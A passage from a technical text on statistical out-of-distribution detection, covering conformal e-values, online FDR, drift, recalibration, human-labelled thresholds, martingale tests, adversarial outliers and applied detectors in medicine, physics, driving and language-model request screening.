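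$$\text{FDP} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i \text{ inlier}} e_i.$$

The expected value of the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$, however the e-values depend on each other. For a positive detection statistic $T$, one conformal e-value is

$$e(x) = \frac{(n+1)\,T(x)}{T(x) + T_1 + \dots + T_n}.$$

The corresponding values for the $n+1$ inputs add up to $n+1$, so by exchangeability each has an expected value of 1. This e-value can be much weaker evidence than a conformal p-value, because a statistic ten times the calibration average gives an e-value of only about 10. But the average of several e-values is also an e-value, so a team can average the results from several random splits of its data instead of relying on one.

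### Batches and streams

All these procedures need the whole batch before they can flag any input. In the list of ten p-values, the procedure flags the third input only because the fourth and fifth also have small p-values. A system that must accept or reject each input on arrival cannot wait for the rest of the batch. If the system uses a fixed threshold, it controls the false positive rate but not the FDR.

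If a short delay is acceptable, the system can collect inputs for an hour and test them together. This controls the FDR within each batch, but not necessarily the share of all alarms that are false. Suppose 99 of 100 batches contain only inliers. With a target FDR of 10%, the procedure may raise at least one false alarm in about ten of them. If it also catches five OOD inputs in the remaining batch, at least about two-thirds of all alarms are false.

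Online FDR procedures decide whether to flag each input as soon as it arrives. They set a significance level $\alpha_i$ for the $i$-th input before computing its p-value. One common rule keeps the sum of all levels so far at or below $\alpha$ times the number of inputs flagged so far, or $\alpha$ itself if none has been flagged. The sum bounds the expected number of false alarms, so dividing it by the number of flagged inputs gives an estimate of the FDP. Each alarm allows higher levels later, while a long run without alarms forces them down. If a system with a 10% target flags nothing among its first 1,000 inputs, their levels average at most 0.0001. The system needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs to flag an input at that level.

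The usual proofs for online procedures also assume independent p-values, which a fixed calibration set does not provide. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative that adds each input to the calibration set after testing it, so each new input is compared with all the earlier ones. The p-values are then independent if every input is an inlier, but adding an OOD input to the calibration set breaks the exchangeability that this result requires. Calibration-conditional p-values can be used with a fixed calibration set. Given that set, the p-values of independent new inputs are independent, and they are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. Reaching a level of 0.0001 with the Simes adjustment of Bates and colleagues would require about 46,000 calibration inputs.

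## Keeping the false positive rate in deployment

A calibrated threshold controls the false positive rate only while new inliers remain exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and ordinary data change over time. Suppose a detection statistic is normally distributed among inliers, and a clinic's new camera raises the statistic's average by half a standard deviation. The 5% threshold, set 1.645 standard deviations above the old average, is only 1.145 above the new one, so the detector now flags 12.6% of ordinary photographs. The false positive rate exceeds its target by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, as the table shows.

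| Target FPR | Actual FPR after a rise of half a standard deviation | Actual FPR after a fall of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.02% |

A downward drift reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses OOD inputs that a recalibrated one would catch. The typicality test raises more false alarms when the log-likelihoods drift in either direction, because it flags values that are too high or too low. If the log-likelihoods are normally distributed and their mean shifts by half a standard deviation, a 5% typicality test flags 7.9% of inliers.

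Changes in software can have the same effect as a new camera, since the method used to resize images also affects their likelihoods.

### Harmless drift and harmful shifts

In deployment, "inlier" has to mean an input that the user wants accepted. Photographs from a new camera are OOD by the strict definition, but if the clinic's diagnostic model still works on them, the clinic wants the detector to accept them. It wants the detector to flag only photographs the model cannot handle, such as those of an unfamiliar skin condition.

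The detection statistic alone cannot make this distinction. If new-camera photographs and unfamiliar lesions both shift its distribution up by half a standard deviation without changing its shape, no threshold or batch test on its values alone can separate them. Separating them requires other information, such as the camera model recorded in the file, an expert's judgement or the correct diagnoses.

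Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from health records. A moderate shift towards younger patients changes the distribution of ages but is harmless, because the training data contain many younger patients and their risk is easier to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those in the training data also changes the distribution of ages, but is harmful.

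In their experiment with data from a medical expenditure survey, a standard sequential test for changes in the data raised an alarm over harmless drift. They changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, contained it even more often after the change.

### Recalibrating on recent data

The simplest remedy for drift is to recalibrate on recent inliers. This restores the guarantee if people have verified that the inputs are inliers and the data distribution then stays the same until the next recalibration. Verification takes work, so a team may be tempted to recalibrate on unchecked inputs.

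Suppose a detector with a 5% false positive rate receives 9,500 inliers and 500 OOD inputs in a week, with no drift. It flags 475 of the inliers and 250 of the OOD inputs. The table shows the false positive rate after recalibrating at 5% on different parts of this data, if the detected OOD inputs have larger statistics than every inlier and the undetected ones have small statistics.

| Inputs used for recalibration | New FPR |
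|---|---|
| all 10,000, unchecked | 2.6% |
| the 9,275 accepted inputs, unchecked | 9.9% |
| the accepted inputs and the 475 wrongly flagged inliers | 5.1% |
| only the 9,500 inliers, all verified | 5.0% |

Recalibrating only on accepted inputs is the worst choice because it removes the most extreme inliers, which determine the threshold. Even with no OOD inputs, each round cuts off another 5% of the remaining inliers, so after ten recalibrations the detector flags 43% of all inliers.

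Checking the flagged inputs and returning the inliers to the calibration data fixes most of this problem. The undetected OOD inputs stay in the calibration data, but here they raise the false positive rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

Undetected OOD inputs in the calibration data matter more after a downward drift. If the inliers' average statistic has fallen by half a standard deviation, the old threshold flags only 1.6% of them, and recalibration should lower the threshold. But if the 250 undetected OOD inputs lie just below the old threshold, they make up about half of the largest 5% of calibration values. The threshold then falls too little and gives a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 5%. OOD inputs with statistics between this threshold and the correct one go undetected.

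### Weighting for a known change in the mix

If a team knows how the inliers have changed, it can reweight the old calibration set instead of collecting a new one. Let $f$ be the density of the calibration inliers and $g$ the density of the new ones. Each input gets the weight $w(x) = g(x)/f(x)$, and the weighted conformal p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,T_i \ge T(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

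With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Prinster and colleagues use a version that breaks ties at random.

The skin-lesion detector described earlier flags half of the photographs from an older camera and 4.1% of the rest. The older camera took 2% of the calibration photographs, but it takes 20% of the photographs at a new clinic. Without adjustment, the false positive rate there is $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 4.1\% \approx 13.3\%$. The correct weights, $0.20/0.02 = 10$ for the older camera and $0.80/0.98 \approx 0.82$ for the others, bring the rate back to 5%.

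Uneven weights make the calibration less precise. The effective sample size, commonly measured as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is about 377 for the 1,000 calibration photographs in this example. The smallest possible p-value for a photograph from the older camera is $10/1010 \approx 1\%$, so a detector with a 0.1% threshold could never flag one.

Weighting assumes that photographs from each camera look the same as before and that only the proportion from each camera has changed. It does not work for a camera absent from the calibration set, because $f$ is then zero for its photographs and the weight is infinite.

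The weights are often unknown, so a classifier estimates them by learning to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. This is risky if the new inputs include OOD inputs, because the classifier may recognise an OOD input as typical of the new data and give it a very large weight. Since $w(x)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the p-value then approaches 1 and the detector accepts the input. To avoid this, a team can estimate the weights from verified inliers or from a recorded variable such as the camera model.

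### Thresholds that follow human labels

People who check inputs during deployment can also supply labels for continuously adjusting the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) propose such a system in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, for settings such as brain-scan diagnosis, where experts already examine whatever the detector flags. They count inliers as positive, so the false positive rate their method controls is the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

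The method works as follows:

1. At the start, an expert labels every input.
2. Once the system has a usable threshold, the expert labels every flagged input and a random share $r$ of the accepted ones (20% in the experiments).
3. For each possible threshold, the system estimates the share of OOD inputs it would miss. An OOD input found in the random sample of accepted inputs counts $1/r$ times, to represent those nobody checked.
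4. The system uses the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate, plus a margin for sampling error, at or below the target.

If the distributions don't change, then with a chosen probability the miss rate stays within the target at all times after an initial period. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results for power, because the system receives labelled examples from the out-distribution it has to detect.

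The system can need many labels. In simulations with a 5% target false positive rate, it needed about 1,770 inputs to find its first usable threshold when 20% of inputs were OOD, and about 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 OOD inputs. These simulations used a smaller margin than the one in the proof, with constants tuned on simulated coin tosses.

The method also doesn't limit how many inliers the detector flags. In a simulation by Vishwakarma and colleagues, with statistics drawn from two normal distributions, the threshold that misses exactly 5% of the OOD inputs flags about 11% of the inliers. If the inliers drift, the miss rate stays the same but the experts' workload changes. A change in the out-distribution makes the estimate out of date, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the most recent labelled OOD inputs. A shorter window adapts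 faster but requires a wider margin, so the detector flags more inliers.

To control false alarms on inliers, a team can apply the same sampling scheme to labelled inliers. *ASAT* (2025) also uses human labels to update the detection statistic itself. Conformal calibration of an updated statistic would require inliers that were not used to update it.

### Sequential tests for drift

A team needs to know when the data have changed enough to require recalibration. Testing for drift every day at a 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. A conformal martingale avoids this by accumulating evidence from a stream of p-values while controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

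The idea is to bet against the hypothesis that the p-values are uniform. Starting with a wealth of 1, the test multiplies it by $h(p_t)$ after each p-value, where $h$ is a non-negative function whose average over uniform p-values is 1:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} h(p_i).$$

If the p-values really are uniform and independent, no betting strategy can expect to gain. Ville's inequality then gives, for any $c > 1$,

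$$\Pr(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

An alarm at $c = 100$ therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the test runs.

One of the bets in *WATCH* is $h(p) = 1.5 - p$, which increases the wealth when p-values are small. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values were exact before the drift and the statistic has since risen by half a standard deviation, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.095 per inlier on average, so the wealth reaches 100 after about 50 inliers.

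The p-values are independent only if each input is added to the calibration set after it is tested. With a fixed calibration set, small calibration errors affect every p-value in the same way, so a long-running test can raise an alarm even when the data haven't drifted. OOD inputs also produce small p-values, so an alarm on unlabelled inputs may mean either that ordinary data have drifted or that more OOD inputs are arriving.

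The strong guarantee can also delay detection, because a martingale whose value has fallen during a long stable period must first rise back to its earlier level. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by adding up the gains from every possible starting time, but it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ inputs. With $c = 20{,}000$ and 10,000 inputs a day, false alarms could come as often as every two days on average.

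*WATCH* runs two martingales in parallel. One uses only the inputs and detects any change in them. When it passes a set level, the other begins to reweight the calibration data, and it raises an alarm only if the weighted p-values still look wrong. Prinster and colleagues interpret the results as follows:

- If only the input martingale rises, the inputs have changed but weighting can correct for it.
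- If both rise, the inputs have changed too much for weighting to correct.
- If only the weighted martingale rises, the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed.

In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, the standard martingale raised an alarm even when the change was mild and more than half of the photographs were unaltered. The weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the highest brightness level, with 70% of the photographs altered. For the p-values to be independent, a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. The fifth adds it and states that the experiments are unaffected.

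The weighted martingale needs the correct label for every input, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. A label-free OOD detector can run only the input martingale, which doesn't distinguish harmless drift from harmful shifts.

### Video frames and other correlated inputs

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they are not exchangeable with frames from other recordings. If the statistic hardly varies within a car journey, a calibration set of 10,000 frames from 20 journeys contains only about 20 independent values. With a 5% target, the actual false positive rate then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 10,000 independent frames. False alarms also come in bursts, because a journey with one unusual frame tends to have many.

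Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector for camera frames in self-driving cars. A VAE trained on ordinary frames generates several reconstructions of each new frame. The detector scores each reconstruction by how badly it fits the frame, then ranks that score against those of calibration frames to get a p-value. It combines the p-values in a martingale that multiplies the terms $\varepsilon p_i^{\varepsilon-1}$ and averages the result over $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The martingale grows when many p-values are small, so one unusual value is less likely to cause an alarm.

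They tested the VAE in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with another neural network that learns to map ordinary frames close to a single point. In one task, heavy simulated rain caused errors in an emergency braking system's distance estimates. They report very few false alarms, a detection delay under a second and a running time comparable to that of the driving networks.

The simulation results are encouraging, but Ville's inequality doesn't apply to this martingale because the p-values come from reconstructions of the same frame and are therefore dependent. In the extreme case of ten identical p-values and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the product reaches 100 whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.10. This happens for about 10% of inliers, whereas the inequality would limit it to 1%. The method also uses empirical p-values, which can be zero, and a single zero makes the martingale infinite.

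The team can solve both problems by calibrating on whole journeys. It computes one number for each journey, such as the largest value the martingale reaches, and ranks a new journey's number against those of the calibration journeys. If the journeys are exchangeable, this controls the share of ordinary journeys with a false alarm, however strongly the frames are correlated. A 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration journeys, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

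### Auditing the actual false positive rate

To find out whether the false positive rate is still on target, a team can draw a random sample of inputs, have people identify the inliers, and count how many of these the detector flagged. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 verified inliers, the estimate is 5% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. After the half-standard-deviation drift, the detector would flag about 126 of the 1,000, and the interval from 10.5% to 14.7% would reveal the problem. For a 0.1% target, 1,000 inliers are too few. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

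Checking only flagged inputs takes less work but can be misleading, because it measures the share of alarms that are false rather than the false positive rate. The table compares two months in which the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs. In the second month, ordinary data have drifted and OOD inputs are ten times as common.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers received | 9,900 | 9,000 |
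| OOD inputs received | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inliers flagged | 495 | 1,134 |
| OOD inputs flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 85% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 12.6% |

A team that looked only at the alarms would think the detector had improved. Dividing false alarms by all inputs would give 5.0% and 11.3%, which are close to the false positive rates as long as OOD inputs are rare. But this requires checking every flagged input, and it gives no information about missed OOD inputs.

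The sampling scheme of Vishwakarma and colleagues gives a better audit. In the first month, people could label all 585 flagged inputs and a random 5% (about 471) of the 9,415 accepted ones. Suppose they find 495 inliers among the flagged inputs and 470 in the sample. The estimated number of accepted inliers is then $470/0.05 = 9{,}400$, and the estimated false positive rate is $495/(495 + 9{,}400) \approx 5.0\%$. With these 1,056 labels, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points, because the audit includes every false alarm.

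The same audit estimates the miss rate poorly when OOD inputs are rare. The detector missed ten OOD inputs that month, and a 5% sample of accepted inputs has a 60% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the estimate is 20 misses. In either design, people should label inputs without seeing the detector's decision, because it could influence their judgement.

### Inputs designed to evade the detector

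An attacker who submits OOD inputs cannot change the false positive rate of a fixed, calibrated detector, because that rate depends only on inliers and the calibration set. The guarantee can fail if the attacker's inputs enter the recalibration data.

The guarantee on the false positive rate doesn't extend to power. The typicality statistic depends only on the log-likelihood, so an attacker who can compute it may be able to adjust an image's contrast or add faint noise until its log-likelihood matches the inlier average. The typicality statistic is then zero and the p-value is 1, although the image still shows a house number. Adding the score statistic gives the attacker another condition to meet but doesn't guarantee detection.

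In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the OOD images that a detector would most confidently accept. They varied the geometry and colours of existing images and generated new ones with a network trained on the OOD dataset. The search used only the detector's output values.

Six detectors had AUROCs above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but between 0.17 and 0.89 on the hardest generated house numbers. A detector's resistance to small changes in pixel values did not reliably predict its resistance to the generated images. Plain likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++ already failed on the original SVHN images, and their AUROCs fell to zero on the generated ones. The study didn't include the typicality test, the score statistic or Fisher's combination of the two.

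An attack on the main model is easier to detect if it isn't also designed to evade the detector. Cai and Koutsoukos report that their method can detect lines painted on a simulated road to steer a self-driving car off course, but those lines were designed to mislead only the driving network.

### Applied systems and their cost

None of the drift, feedback and application studies discussed here ran a detector in live use. Prinster and colleagues used existing datasets, Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated input streams, and Cai and Koutsoukos used a driving simulator. Recent work in medicine, physics and language models also relies on benchmarks or offline analysis.

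*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that follows an image through five steps of a diffusion model's noising process and measures how the diffusion score changes. This takes 55 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 940 for a detector based on reconstruction error. Using diffusion models trained on large medical datasets and reused across six benchmarks, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.833 for classes absent from the inlier data and 0.937 for images from other datasets.

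If the ordinary data change, a hospital using this method could recalibrate with little computation by keeping the diffusion model and refitting only the curve that describes inlier values. But detection still depends on the diffusion model's training data. On a blood-cell benchmark, a model trained on tissue images had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.597 for one trained on ordinary photographs. Abdi and colleagues tested public collections of small medical images and chest X-rays, not a hospital's incoming scans, and they report AUROCs rather than the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

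In Araz and Spannowsky's particle-physics study, the false positive rate on held-out data was close to the target overall. At a 5% false positive rate, one of the calibrated autoencoders flagged about 75% of jets from processes that produce electrons or muons, which are unusual in ordinary jets. It flagged fewer jets from Higgs bosons decaying to gluons. The study analyzed public datasets offline, and its calibration and test jets came from the same sample. To keep its false positive rate on real collisions, a detector calibrated on simulated jets would also need the simulation to match the real background.

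Barkley and colleagues propose screening a request to a language model after the model has read it but before it begins to answer. Their detector, ReSCOPED, reuses vectors the model has already computed, which helps keep the added time to 5.4 milliseconds for the larger Qwen3 model on a consumer graphics card. A flagged request could be refused or sent to another system. They tested the detector on CLINC150, a benchmark of short requests, not on live traffic.

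They also suggest testing the request repeatedly as the model reads it. In their example, an ordinary request starts above the threshold and falls below it as more words arrive, so a system that refused as soon as the value was above the threshold would have rejected it. Testing after every word gives each request many chances to cause a false alarm. To keep the false positive rate at 1% per request, a team could calibrate the threshold on the largest value reached during each ordinary request, just as it would calibrate on whole car journeys.
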